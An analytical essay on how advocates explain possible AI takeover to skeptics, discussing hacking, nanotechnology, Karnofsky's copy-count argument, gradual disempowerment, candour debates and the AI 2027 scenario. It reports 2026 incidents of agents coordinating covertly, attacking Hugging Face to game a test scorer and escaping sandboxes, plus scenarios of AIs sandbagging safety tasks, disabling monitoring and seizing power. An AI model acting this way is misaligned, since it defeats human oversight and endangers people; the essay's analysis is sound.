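People who favor familiar examples illustrate the difference with two invented conversations, in which a doubter asks how an AI could take over if it is stuck inside the internet. In one, the speaker says the AI will be smart enough to find a way, such as nanotechnology. The doubter isn't convinced, so the speaker hands over a copy of *Nanosystems*, Drexler's technical book on molecular machines. The doubter, who never took chemistry, points out that nobody has built any of this and remains unconvinced.

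In the other conversation, the speaker says the AI could hack the world's computers and hold them and their data hostage. The doubter objects that people would refuse its demands. The speaker then offers a list of things connected to the internet, along with how hard each would be to repair and examples of human hackers attacking them.

By the end of the hacking conversation, the doubter has moved from "it can't" to "we wouldn't give in". That is a claim about how people behave under pressure, and there is plenty of historical evidence about that. However, the same person wrote both sides, and the conversation stops before the doubter can respond to the list. A real doubter might reply that making a ransom demand falls far short of controlling the world.

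The advice also has a logical basis. An argument can't make people more confident of its conclusion if they find the premises less plausible than the conclusion. Takeover is at least as likely as takeover by any one pathway, so a convincing example sets a minimum for the overall probability. If a listener thinks there is a 2% chance that nanofactories are possible, the nanotechnology scenario can't set a minimum above 2%, however well the speaker tells it. Hacking is certainly possible, so doubts about the technology don't limit a hacking scenario in this way, although the listener may doubt that hacking would be enough for a takeover.

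Supporters make a similar distinction among the abilities an AI might have. They think that mentioning nanotechnology, recursive self-improvement or superhuman manipulation loses many listeners. Speed, memory and planning rarely do, because people already know that computers are fast, store huge amounts of data and beat the best human players at chess and Go. The evidence for this is a few people's experience of such conversations, not a survey. The Go example is also open to the objection skeptics raise about AlphaZero, that a coup, unlike a board game, has no fixed rules.

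Listeners can also check a familiar means more easily. Anyone can read about past cyberattacks in an evening, but judging the nanotechnology scenario takes a technical education, or a long book on a subject the listener already suspects is nonsense. A listener may reasonably skip that book, just as most people dismiss homeopathy without reading its literature. But listeners who can check an example can also find its mistakes, so a speaker who describes a cyberattack to a network engineer should expect to be corrected.

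### Weirdness points

Peter Wildeford (2014), in *You have a set amount of “weirdness points”. Spend them wisely*, described credibility as a limited resource. He was writing for effective altruists, who look for the most effective ways to do good. He argued that people take strange opinions less seriously, and that one strange opinion makes a person's other opinions seem stranger too. So someone who asks friends to donate half their income to MIRI, become vegan, sign up to have their bodies frozen after death and demand open borders will meet a lot of resistance. Wildeford guessed that asking for just one of these would work much better.

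Each unfamiliar step in a takeover scenario makes the speaker less credible. An audience that stops trusting the speaker over nanobots will also doubt the claim that an AI's aims might conflict with ours. That claim matters more because every pathway to takeover depends on it.

This extends the original idea, which was about a person's opinions and appearance, not the steps of an argument. Wildeford warned at the outset that his evidence wasn't very strong. Critics replied that nobody has a fixed number of points, and that an unorthodox belief makes some people listen more closely, including the independent-minded and influential people a new cause needs most. Wildeford accepted these as refinements and said he had meant the advice for advocacy, particularly by people who aren't famous.

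In 2022 he wrote that he was unsure whether the post had done more good than harm. By then he thought the movement was credible enough to be weird, and that its weirdness had brought attention to neglected subjects such as AI risk. The 2014 post had suggested that effective altruists might leave AI risk to MIRI and say less about it elsewhere. A reader who followed that suggestion would never have had to choose a pathway, so the budget can be an argument for avoiding the subject. The budget also leaves open whether it is honest to keep quiet about one's stranger beliefs.

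### Which familiar pathway

The most obvious existing means of takeover is control of networked infrastructure. Payments, electricity, transport and communications all depend on connected computers, and an AI that controlled enough of those computers could shut these services down, or threaten to, until people obeyed. Criminals already do this on a small scale. This pathway better explains how an AI could coerce people than how it could replace them, because the AI depends on the same power grid.

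An AI could also win by force of numbers. Karnofsky makes this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He sets superintelligence aside and imagines a system that can do whatever a human can do while working remotely from a computer. Following a report by Cotra, he assumes that developing such a system takes far more computing power than running it. The number of copies that the developer could then run is, roughly,

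copies = computing power used in training ÷ computing power needed to run one copy for a year.

He estimates that the developer could run several hundred million copies. That is more than 1,000 times as many people as work at Intel or Google, more than 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one. The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions, but the argument holds even if it is much too high. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, the developer could still run tens of millions.

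Karnofsky compares these systems to a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Most people would be alarmed by that, even though the attackers have no bodies on Earth. He grants that people could make takeover harder by unplugging the servers. But he expects AI systems to be working throughout the economy by then, and thinks a large population of them would find some way to stay running. He also expects warning signs, but they might not help, because revolutions often turn from quiet to fighting as soon as people see a chance of winning. He doesn't think it would help for many companies and governments to have their own AI systems if the systems cooperated with each other against humans.

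Almost everything in Karnofsky's scenario is familiar except the number of AI systems and their cooperation. The cooperation matters more, because billions of human workers already exist and could overpower any government if they all wanted the same thing at once. Karnofsky openly assumes that people will, "for some weird reason", keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow them, and he leaves the reason for later posts. His argument therefore works as an existence proof, but it gives a skeptic who doubts the motive no reason to change their mind. It may also require some new technology, since the AI systems might have to develop powerful weapons to win.

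In gradual disempowerment, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025, people give AI systems more and more work and decisions because the systems are cheaper or better, until companies and governments no longer need or serve people. The AI systems don't have to win a fight for this to happen, and each step looks like an ordinary software purchase. "Just unplug it" is a poor answer to this scenario because by the time people wanted to do that, they might depend on the systems for food and wages.

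The drawback is that a speaker can't say when people would lose control, and the early stages sound like progress. A listener may also accept the whole account and still reject the idea of a sudden takeover, which many speakers want to warn about. But one scenario can include both. Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of making AI systems numerous and powerful, because it is profitable, and the systems in his example don't try to take over until they can win.

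Some skeptics reject nanotechnology but insist on an example of how an AI could kill people. One speaker reports that a pandemic scenario may have persuaded such listeners better and seemed less like science fiction to them. The AI in this scenario keeps a small group of people alive to maintain its hardware, which addresses the objection that a virus would kill the people who run the power stations. The report is very weak evidence, because it rests on fewer than ten people and nobody assigned them to one scenario or the other. The speaker's explanation is more useful than the report itself. It is that an example that sounds like a film may hurt the case less than one that depends on taking a side in a fierce technical dispute.

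A speaker can also combine several familiar means, such as fraud, bribery, hacking and fake news. An AI might use every opportunity for them at once, much as a wildfire burns whatever gets hot enough. The wildfire comparison helps listeners who would otherwise picture a human villain with a grudge. However, the scenario has so many parts that it is less likely to happen as described.

### The break-ins of 2026

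In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, a large group of its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked a real company. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found over six days at OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research.

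OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Many of them had been working on tasks that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, and were looking for a way to trick the program that scored the tests. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

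Nobody had told these agents to attack Hugging Face, and the investigators found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Yet of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main period of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. The case is relevant to doubters who believe a program can do only what someone has told it to do.

The incident also makes Karnofsky's assumption about cooperation less strange. Agents with separate tasks divided up the work, and some risked failing their own test to get information for the others. But they were cooperating to pass a test, which is very different from cooperating to take over. Greenblatt, summarizing the findings, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

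The attack on Hugging Face then faded. By the morning of July 12, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator the investigators had identified, and the attack had produced little that helped to trick the scoring program. On this evidence, the agents gained access to real systems but not lasting control. But Wijk and colleagues studied only July 7 to 13 and didn't examine the full extent of the security breach, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI has said that the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after July 13.

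Anthropic searched its own tests for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The runs affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner.

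These cases support a narrower claim than the attack on Hugging Face does. The models were told to break into a fictional target, and most of the time they treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic saw no evidence that any of them pursued a goal of its own or deliberately tried to escape.

The three models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real in all four of its runs and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but returned to its belief that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. An internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped. Anthropic hopes that this reflects progress but warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' aims. That reading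 is reasonable, but it also suits Anthropic's interests, since Anthropic trained the models.

A similar breach followed in the autumn. According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026), a security researcher was running tests with ARTEX, a free program that lets AI agents carry out attacks largely by themselves, when an agent escaped its isolated test environment. It broke into an internal sales application at WorkOS, which provides tools for software developers. The researcher later deleted the customer data the agent had obtained.

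Criminals and spies have used ARTEX deliberately. The security company CrowdStrike reported that a group linked to China used it against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, with a person steering the agents at key decisions. These attacks are misuse by humans, so they aren't evidence of what an AI would do unprompted. But a speaker can use them to show that an AI doesn't need superhuman skill to get into systems where it shouldn't be. Google's researchers described the current use of such tools as unsophisticated but effective, and the Claude models in Anthropic's cases also relied on basic techniques.

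Cotra thinks the attack on Hugging Face shows much more. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that people knew about six months earlier, when single agents altered tests or looked up answers. She expects that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company. She finds it plausible that such agents could disable the company's monitoring, recruit newer models and gradually gain control of AI development, while governments and armies came to depend on the results.

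This scenario is a good example of the strategy because it starts from something that has happened. But "more than 50% of the way" isn't a probability, and nobody knows how much is left to do. The later steps could be much harder than the first.

A commenter on Cotra's post asked what the mechanism of a takeover would be and listed nanotechnology, superhuman persuasion, a robot coup, and biological and nuclear weapons. The commenter thought most of these wouldn't be available within six months. Another reader explained that the six months applied only to the first step. The first commenter found this helpful and concluded that a takeover would probably rely on nuclear force. Even with a real incident to discuss and an investigator explaining it, readers returned within a few comments to the missing account of how a takeover would happen.

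### When listeners propose a fix

A listener who believes an example may immediately propose a fix for it. If an AI could trick a laboratory worker into making something dangerous, the listener suggests stricter laboratory rules. If it could hack weapons, they suggest keeping weapons off the internet, and if it could persuade people to build it a robot army, they suggest banning robot armies. Politicians might put these measures in a bill and consider the problem solved. People who work in security find this maddening, because any complex system has many weak points and an attacker who finds one blocked will try another.

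The 2026 incidents prompted the same reaction. One reader of Cotra's post asked why OpenAI hadn't run its tests on a machine with no internet access at all. Doing so would have made the attack much harder, but this fix works only if everyone applies it correctly every time. Anthropic thought its own test environments had no internet access, and it discovered the mistake about three months after the earliest incident.

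The example can also lead people to the wrong fix. Someone who hears about a mildly misbehaving AI might suggest keeping a simpler system in reserve or banning one type of product. Either might help in the mild case but would do very little against a system capable of killing everyone.

Speakers usually reply that their list is incomplete and that a superintelligence would see possibilities people have missed. This is true, but editors cut it first when making a short clip. Some speakers therefore try to build the caveat into every sentence, for instance by saying that an AI could attack through the power grid or any of a thousand other systems. They admit that this soon sounds like a politician avoiding a question. Listeners also can't check a warning about unknown methods. Giving two examples that need different fixes probably works better. Even if engineers somehow closed every hole in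 computer security, an AI could still blackmail or deceive the people who use the computers.

Supporters also argue that it is better for people to believe in a fixable threat than in no threat at all. Someone who thinks AI can't affect the physical world has no reason to support any precaution, while someone who fears an attack on the power grid will support at least one and may listen to the next example. This is a plausible guess about psychology, but the person who fears a grid attack might instead feel that the problem is solved and stop listening. At least one supporter concedes that drawing attention to fixable risks could make the whole strategy a mistake.

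The listener may also be right, because some fixes do work, and a speaker who dismisses them all makes the threat sound like magic again. Fixes, like refutations, vary in how many scenarios they rule out. Keeping weapons off the internet blocks only one route to takeover. Reliably detecting AI systems running where nobody has authorised them would obstruct most sudden takeovers, but that doesn't seem close. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations, and neither of the two that Anthropic reached had noticed.

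## Stating strange beliefs openly

Some people who warn about AI takeover think speakers should say what they believe, including the parts that sound like fiction, and admit that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. They think a speaker who expects a superintelligence to use nanotechnology but talks only about hacking is making a mistake, and often a dishonest one.

### The argument under *AGI Ruin*

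Readers of *AGI Ruin*, the essay that contains Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario, argued about this in the comments. One wished the essay had made clearer that nanotechnology is sufficient for takeover but not necessary. This commenter thought existing weapons would be enough. An AI could seize nuclear arsenals and start a war, or engineer a deadly pathogen that infects most people before anyone can stop it. Listeners could follow these scenarios without knowing anything about Drexler's work.

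A commenter called sullyj3 agreed, and said that people who worry about AI really underestimate how much talk of futuristic technology puts listeners off. Another commenter replied that if humanity can't talk about things that sound like science fiction, "then we just die". The main feature of advanced AI is that it makes other new technologies possible, so any serious discussion of it soon reaches things that don't exist yet. The reply then gave five objections to opening with the normal-sounding material and adding the strange parts only after people have accepted the rest:

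1. Much of the discussion and research happens in public. If people had to hold it in private to look normal, a lot of it wouldn't happen.
2. Nobody controls the order in which readers meet the ideas, because blog posts, papers and social media exchanges reach newcomers and experts alike.
3. The strategy is dishonest or manipulative. It encourages other behaviour that damages trust, and it drives away people with higher standards.
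4. Many of the core arguments have no normal-sounding version, so a speaker has to skip them or use much weaker ones.
5. It attracts people who can't stand anything that sounds like science fiction, but it loses people who will discuss a strange idea on its merits and who notice when somebody has softened an argument for publicity.

The same commenter doubted that the whole field could stay respectable now and state its strange beliefs later. Nobody had said what would trigger the change, and by then the field might be full of people with false beliefs doing irrelevant work. The commenter expected candour to be the better strategy overall, though not to succeed every time.

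### How well the objections hold up

Yudkowsky's essay supports the point about reading order. He opens by admitting that he has failed several times to write a well-organised list of his reasons. He says readers arrive with different ideas about why humanity would survive, and some get loudly upset if he doesn't address theirs first. Outsiders also read what insiders write for each other, which is how the critic Torres came to quote "diamondoid bacteria".

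A movement's writing is public and people can read it in any order, but that counts against staging only as a plan for the whole movement. Someone giving a half-hour talk or having lunch with a senator can still choose what to say first. The senator may look the speaker up afterwards and find the nanobot scenarios, so the order must still seem honest then.

Starting with hacking because it is easier to follow deceives nobody. Staging is manipulative when the speaker holds back the strange part until listeners have committed themselves, for fear that they would leave if they heard it sooner. A speaker can test for this by asking whether they could announce the plan at the start. It is easy to say "I also take some stranger possibilities seriously, and I'll come to them," but listeners would leave if they were told they'd hear the strange part only once they were on the speaker's side.

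sullyj3 replied that they weren't asking anyone to misrepresent their beliefs, only to introduce them gently. sullyj3 also wasn't convinced that nanotechnology would work, a doubt many skeptics share. A speaker with that doubt hides nothing by describing a more plausible pathway, especially if they add, as sullyj3 suggested, that something much smarter than people would probably do stranger things. Yudkowsky therefore has to disclose more than sullyj3 does to be honest here.

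Even Yudkowsky holds back some of his views. *AGI Ruin* argues that whoever first builds a safe and powerful AI must use it for a "pivotal act", meaning something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His usual example, which he doesn't actually recommend, is burning all GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems. He expects every pivotal act he knows of to remain outside what the public is willing to discuss, so he picked one that he could disown if anybody objected. He tells readers he is doing this, which makes the substitution fairly honest, but he is still choosing what to say based on what he thinks an audience will tolerate.

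The commenter claims that many core arguments have no normal version, but gives no examples, and the claim is only partly right. A speaker can state the shared premises of takeover in plain terms, as Karnofsky does when he sets superintelligence aside and argues from the number of AIs. But the claim that a much smarter system would find methods nobody has thought of can't be made to sound normal. Leaving it out changes what listeners conclude, because someone who has heard only about hacking may sensibly decide that better computer security would solve the problem. The commenter's objection is therefore strongest when the omitted belief affects what people ought to do.

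Nobody has counted how many listeners either approach loses. In the comments on the same essay, a master's student in machine learning who had recently become a huge fan of Yudkowsky's earlier work complained that posts like this scare away the person who might solve the problem. The student suggested a little research into how readers react. Another commenter said that Yudkowsky is unusually confrontational and successful among advocates of AI safety, and someone asked how to measure success.

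Whether to state strange beliefs openly may depend on the audience. The commenter who listed the five objections hoped that candour would recruit more of the people most likely to solve the technical problem. A research field can put off most listeners and still succeed if it keeps the right few, but someone who needs a majority in a legislature can't. The objection about losing candid listeners therefore has the least force with the skeptical audiences who most often ask how a takeover would happen.

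### Mentioning nanotechnology without relying on it

The exchange ended with a compromise from Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI. He considered a speaker who wants to persuade smart programmers wary of science fiction, and who thinks nanotechnology will probably matter but isn't needed for the argument. He advised this speaker to be friendly, ask about the other person's views, and show their reasoning. The speaker should also be open about their strange beliefs, and can admit that they sound strange. They should at least mention nanotechnology, even if they base the argument on something else.

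A speaker might argue that an AI could take over through hacking and extortion, then add that they expect something stranger, perhaps involving molecular nanotechnology, but that the argument doesn't depend on it. Listeners then know what the speaker believes and have no reason to feel tricked later. Those who think such nanotechnology is impossible can say so, but they still have to answer the argument about hacking and extortion.

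This works better in a long conversation than in a short one. A television editor may keep the part about molecular machines and cut the sentence about not needing them. Wildeford's warning about weirdness also applies, since even a passing mention may make listeners trust the rest less. But hiding the belief carries a similar risk, because a listener who discovers it later has reason to distrust the speaker both for holding it and for hiding it.

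### Losing to a chess program

Speakers who favour candour usually also admit that they don't know how an AI would win. In his six-minute TED talk, Yudkowsky explained this by comparing humanity to someone playing Stockfish, one of the best chess programs. *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* records him saying that if he could predict exactly where Stockfish would move, he could play that well himself. So a weaker player can expect to lose to a much stronger one without knowing which moves will beat them.

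This is a good answer to a listener who says that nobody can expect a defeat without knowing how it will come about. People often have better grounds for predicting a result than for predicting the steps that lead to it. But they do need some grounds, and in chess these come from a long record of past games. The standard rating system turns that record into a forecast:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

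where D is the stronger player's lead in rating points, a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A player who leads by 400 points should score about 0.91 per game. The formula is useful because rated players have played many games against opponents of known strength. No superintelligence has ever played against humanity, so a speaker has to argue for the size of the gap, and for its importance, without any such record.

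Chess also has a known goal, and everyone who plays Stockfish knows it is built to win. The analogy assumes that an AI would be playing against humanity at all, which is one of the premises skeptics dispute.

A commenter on the newsletter Pessimists Archive quotes another objection, that chess is bounded, symmetric and easily simulated. Chess players start with the same pieces, whereas humans would start with the power stations, the chip factories and the armies. Skill can't make up for every disadvantage, and even the best player can't checkmate anyone with a lone king. A chess program can also easily try out millions of positions before it moves. An AI planning a takeover would have to predict how banks, soldiers and laboratory equipment behave, and might have to test some of those predictions where people could see.

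The fixed rules of chess limit how badly Stockfish can surprise anyone, since it can't move a bishop like a knight. An AI in the real world has no such limit, which makes the analogy too mild. But the real world also has more room for luck, missing information and third parties, so superior skill may be less decisive there than on a board.

### An air conditioner in the eleventh century

The air conditioner in Yudkowsky's answer to Anderson works because a gas heats up when compressed and cools when it expands. Eleventh-century builders working from the plans wouldn't know this, so they could examine every part and still not know what the machine was for.

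The air conditioner example covers a case that chess can't, in which the stronger side uses a rule the weaker side has never heard of. It suggests that people might watch an AI build something, understand each step, and still fail to see the danger. This is a reasonable worry about any plan that relies on humans checking an AI's designs for safety.

The example is weaker as evidence that an AI would make such discoveries. The people who send the plans back know that the machine works because others have already done the experiments. An AI would have to find the unknown law itself, and skeptics think this would be slow. The example also benefits from hindsight. An eleventh-century inventor could also have imagined a machine that runs forever without fuel, which nobody has ever built. Incomplete knowledge of physics leaves room for surprises but doesn't show which ones are possible.

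Yudkowsky then named some possibilities. An AI might be extremely persuasive, since nobody fully understands the brain and it may have weaknesses to exploit. It might design a virus that gives people a cold and slightly changes their brains to make them easier to persuade. It might build new forms of life, or stronger equivalents made of tightly bonded atoms. He mentioned existing design work on artificial red blood cells that would store oxygen in tiny sapphire vessels and carry a hundred times as much as natural cells. He warned that the further he went, the harder it would be to follow him.

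Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't predict how an AI would take over, but he also described some strange methods it might use. Anderson concluded that Yudkowsky's real guess was something even more devious, and asked how that was a likely pathway. "Which part? That they're smarter than I am? Absolutely," Yudkowsky answered, and the audience laughed. Anderson then asked why AI systems, which have no envy or anger, would want to do any of this.

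The conversation then moved from pathways to a premise they all share. Yudkowsky replied that a system which always wants more of something will want more and more material. He said it might kill everyone as a side effect, to stop people from building a rival superintelligence, or by using up the chemical energy on Earth. One viewer respected Yudkowsky for trying, but thought that the talk assumed too much knowledge and that its anxious tone did damage. The viewer thought a specific takeover scenario would have helped, because the audience was still wondering how a program without a body could escape, but suspected that people would then have argued about whether that scenario could be disproved.

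### When the answer sounds like evasion

To many doubters, "it will be too smart for us to predict" sounds like an excuse. They asked for a plausible story and suspect that the speaker doesn't have one. A commenter at Pessimists Archive had a similar complaint about an article Yudkowsky wrote for *Time*. The commenter called the article emotional manipulation and said they had learned a lot about a girl's lost tooth but "not a lot about why exactly AI is going to kill us all".

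The suspicion is reasonable, because the same reply could protect almost any claim. The reply makes sense only once the listener accepts that AI will be far more capable than people and will work against them. Those two assumptions would explain why nobody can say how AI would win, but the inability to predict how is not by itself a reason to believe that it would.

Another exchange under *AGI Ruin* shows how a speaker can lose track of what the examples are for. The commenter mukashi thought people overestimated how easy it would be to wipe out humanity quickly. CronoDAS fell back on a weaker claim, that several new viruses could destroy industrial civilisation, after which people could no longer stop the AI. mukashi found this more plausible, and horrifying, but said it wasn't what Yudkowsky was claiming. Someone else then pointed out Yudkowsky had offered his plan only as a lower bound.

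This person also noticed that an audience can agree "there must be some way" even if no one has a plan that would survive scrutiny. Each listener may know why one plan would fail and assume that another would work. A biologist might dismiss the engineered virus but believe in the cyberattack, while a security engineer might do the reverse. If they compared notes, they might find that neither plan works.

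The commenter was moderately confident that discussing the plans in public, the obvious remedy, would do more harm than good because the world has enough real weaknesses to exploit. That is a serious reason not to publish detailed instructions for causing a pandemic. But leaving out details gives listeners less to check, so a speaker who withholds them for this reason should say so, and not pretend they would be too clever for anyone to understand.

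### Dinner with an elected official

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares argues that people who fear AI should say so plainly, even, and perhaps especially, if they work in policy. He thinks listeners pick up on a speaker's shame about fearing extinction and will find the fear embarrassing too, but are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats extinction as an obvious and serious threat. He also advises speakers to remember that Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and the most cited researchers in the field share the concern.

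His best-known example is a dinner with an elected official. Soares had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries about recursive self-improvement and a superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map", possibly starting in as little as three years.

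The story shows that the guests misjudged the official they were dining with and wasted an opportunity as a result. It doesn't show that candour changes minds, because the official already held the strange belief. A commenter similarly argued that the anecdote is evidence about which beliefs are now acceptable, not about how to express them. Soares admits that he can't share all the details of such dinners, and that some people have told him politicians just say what they think their supporters want to hear.

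His other evidence is the praise he and Yudkowsky received for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, before it came out. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. People they reached through distant personal connections, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, also responded well.

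Soares acknowledges how selective this evidence is. Few of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction replied, and most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment. He can't recall a failed approach through a distant connection, but he says there probably were some, and the table they used to track their attempts "devolved into chaos". Someone who disliked the book could easily have said they were busy. Some endorsers may also have thought only that the subject deserves discussion. The praise does suggest that blunt language doesn't repel every serious reader, but a speaker can't infer from it how many are repelled.

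Soares also discusses SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. He had advised its drafters, including some friends, to be much more explicit about extinction. One drafter concluded from the veto that this advice was wrong, because the bill had already been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that it had been too timid. Politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance described AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary young industry, and Soares thought this made sense, since nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. He concedes that the episode fits both views. In the comments, he recalls thinking at the time that his version would be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he warns that this might be hindsight.

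### Obvious to whom?

Soares uses "courage" to mean naming the real problem plainly, which he says a speaker can do politely. For example, they can tell a senator "you don't have to agree with me" and then say what they believe. But he also recommends treating the concern as obvious and sensible, and several commenters objected to that advice.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, replied that a speaker shouldn't act as if a belief is obvious when the audience doesn't think it is. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid, is an ideologue, or has no idea how many people disagree. They also lose an easy chance to say "actually that's not obvious, why do you think that?" Shlegeris made this mistake in a talk where he hoped for objections but didn't make that clear enough. He now tries to signal which claims he expects people to accept readily, such as "AI is a huge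 deal," as opposed to harder ones like "the AI might want to take our stuff."

Soares agreed that speakers should consider what their listeners believe, and said he didn't want anyone to condescend or pretend to find something obvious. He had mainly meant that speakers argue over whether the risk is 25% or 90% and forget to say that companies are racing to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing.

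A participant in the discussion of *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us* points out that MIRI's estimate of a more than 90% risk conflicts with the views of almost everyone else who thinks seriously about the issue, including long-time researchers such as Rohin Shah and Paul Christiano, who know the arguments well. A speaker can truthfully tell an audience that many experts see a serious danger, but saying in the same tone that AI will almost certainly kill everyone if anybody builds it would exaggerate how many experts agree.

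People with lower estimates face a different difficulty. One commenter who leaned towards the 25% view refused to say simply that AI development is "ridiculous and should stop", because many ways of stopping it might make things worse. The commenter compared this to Iranian leftists who were confident that the Shah's regime had to end, and were right about the regime but wrong about what would replace it. Another commenter replied that people with such doubts often tell outsiders that stopping is naive, without adding that they would want to stop if it could be done well. The first commenter admitted to sometimes doing this, and now tries to be more consistent about expressing a wish that people just wouldn't build it.

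## Telling one complete story

A listener who has heard about hacking, nanobots and Stockfish still has to work out how they fit together. Some people who warn about AI takeover therefore prefer to tell one continuous story. It starts with AI companies much like today's and ends with AI in control, and a skeptic can point to any step they think wouldn't happen.

Two such stories came out in 2025. *AI 2027*, a website launched in April, gives a date for nearly every event. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky and Soares published in September, contains a story that they ask readers not to take as a prediction.

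### How the authors wrote *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) set out their best guess about how superhuman AI would arrive. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI because he thought it was acting recklessly, and Lifland had an unusually good forecasting record. Lifland told Filan (2026), in the AXRP podcast episode *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that plenty of people said some sort of takeover could happen but weren't working out what it would look like.

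AI 2027 began as a draft of the period up to mid-2025. Its authors then wrote what they thought would happen next, and continued this way until they reached an ending. They threw that draft away and did it again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and got comments from more than 100 readers. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

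They chose dates and numbers because claims about the future are often too vague to check. A definite prediction lets people see years later who was right and gives critics something to disagree with in the meantime. Lifland also thought a story would feel more real to a wide audience than an abstract argument, and more people would read it to the end.

But writing down the most likely event at every point doesn't produce a realistic story. In Lifland's example, something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the likelier option will never include such an event, but the chance of at least one over three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%. So the scenario had to include some events that its authors considered unlikely, and Lifland now thinks it should have included more. He knows that a critic can point to any one of these events and call it absurd.

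### Where the takeover happens

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. By March 2027 it has a system that outperforms the best human programmers, and by September it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Around 300,000 copies of Agent-4 work at about 50 times human speed. Its goals are to keep doing research and gaining influence, and it gives human welfare roughly as much weight as people give the welfare of insects.

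An older system, Agent-3, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety tasks, as though Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to do those tasks badly. OpenBrain's safety researchers learn of this and raise the alarm. A joint committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to stop using Agent-4, while a Chinese rival is two months behind. The story splits here. In the “race” ending, which the authors considered more likely, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using it.

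Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4. By the end of 2027 Agent-5 is a trusted adviser to much of the US government. In 2028 it uses phones and smart glasses to direct human workers as they build factories that make robots, which then build more factories. In 2029 Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart make a deal that both governments mistake for a peace treaty, and a single merged AI replaces the two AIs. The merged AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

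The killing is the most memorable step, but by then the takeover happened more than two years ago. Lifland puts the point of no return at the end of 2027, when nobody has died and the public is in a good mood. The AI gains power through office politics and lobbying. AI 2027 deliberately avoids claiming that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything, because its authors expected readers to balk at that. They think the story would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

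Agent-4 also never tries to escape, though many readers expect a hostile AI to do so. Lifland reasons that because the leading companies own most of the chips, an escaped AI would have little computing power and would soon fall behind the systems still inside. It might also get caught. An AI that stays and looks trustworthy can gain influence over the company and then the government.

This pathway avoids several of the skeptics' practical objections. The AI needs no body at first because people build things for it, and it doesn't kill the workers who run the power stations until robots can replace them. But the pathway works only if Agent-4 has aims of its own and the committee lets it continue.

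### Reception of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* got more attention than its authors expected. Lifland puts the reaction at about the 90th percentile of what he had thought possible, and remembers it as mostly positive, even among people who disagreed but found it worth reading. Yoshua Bengio, the world's most-cited computer scientist, treated it as an illustration when he recommended it, saying that nobody can predict the future but such scenarios help people notice important questions. Manuel, who posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested sharing it with newcomers and skeptics in particular.

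Others doubted the schedule. Five forecasters from FutureSearch studied the models behind the scenario before publication and concluded that AI able to replace the best programmers would take longer to arrive. They expected delays from research bottlenecks, AI companies' commercial incentives and government intervention. The scenario felt farfetched to them then, but a year later one of them wrote that many of its specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. Two other critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, found faults in the timelines model, some of which Lifland acknowledges. These criticisms don't address whether an AI like Agent-4 would turn against its makers, and if the critics are right about the schedule, the same events could still happen a decade later.

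In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) criticise *AI 2027* as a piece of communication. They work for organisations that want the public to demand AI regulation, and they think the scenario won media attention without moving people to act. They say this is because people intuitively underestimate exponential growth, so a story driven by it “feels” unrealistic and is easy to dismiss. Research on judgment supports their general claim about exponential growth, but their paper doesn't test the scenario on readers, and a story that feels unrealistic may still be accurate.

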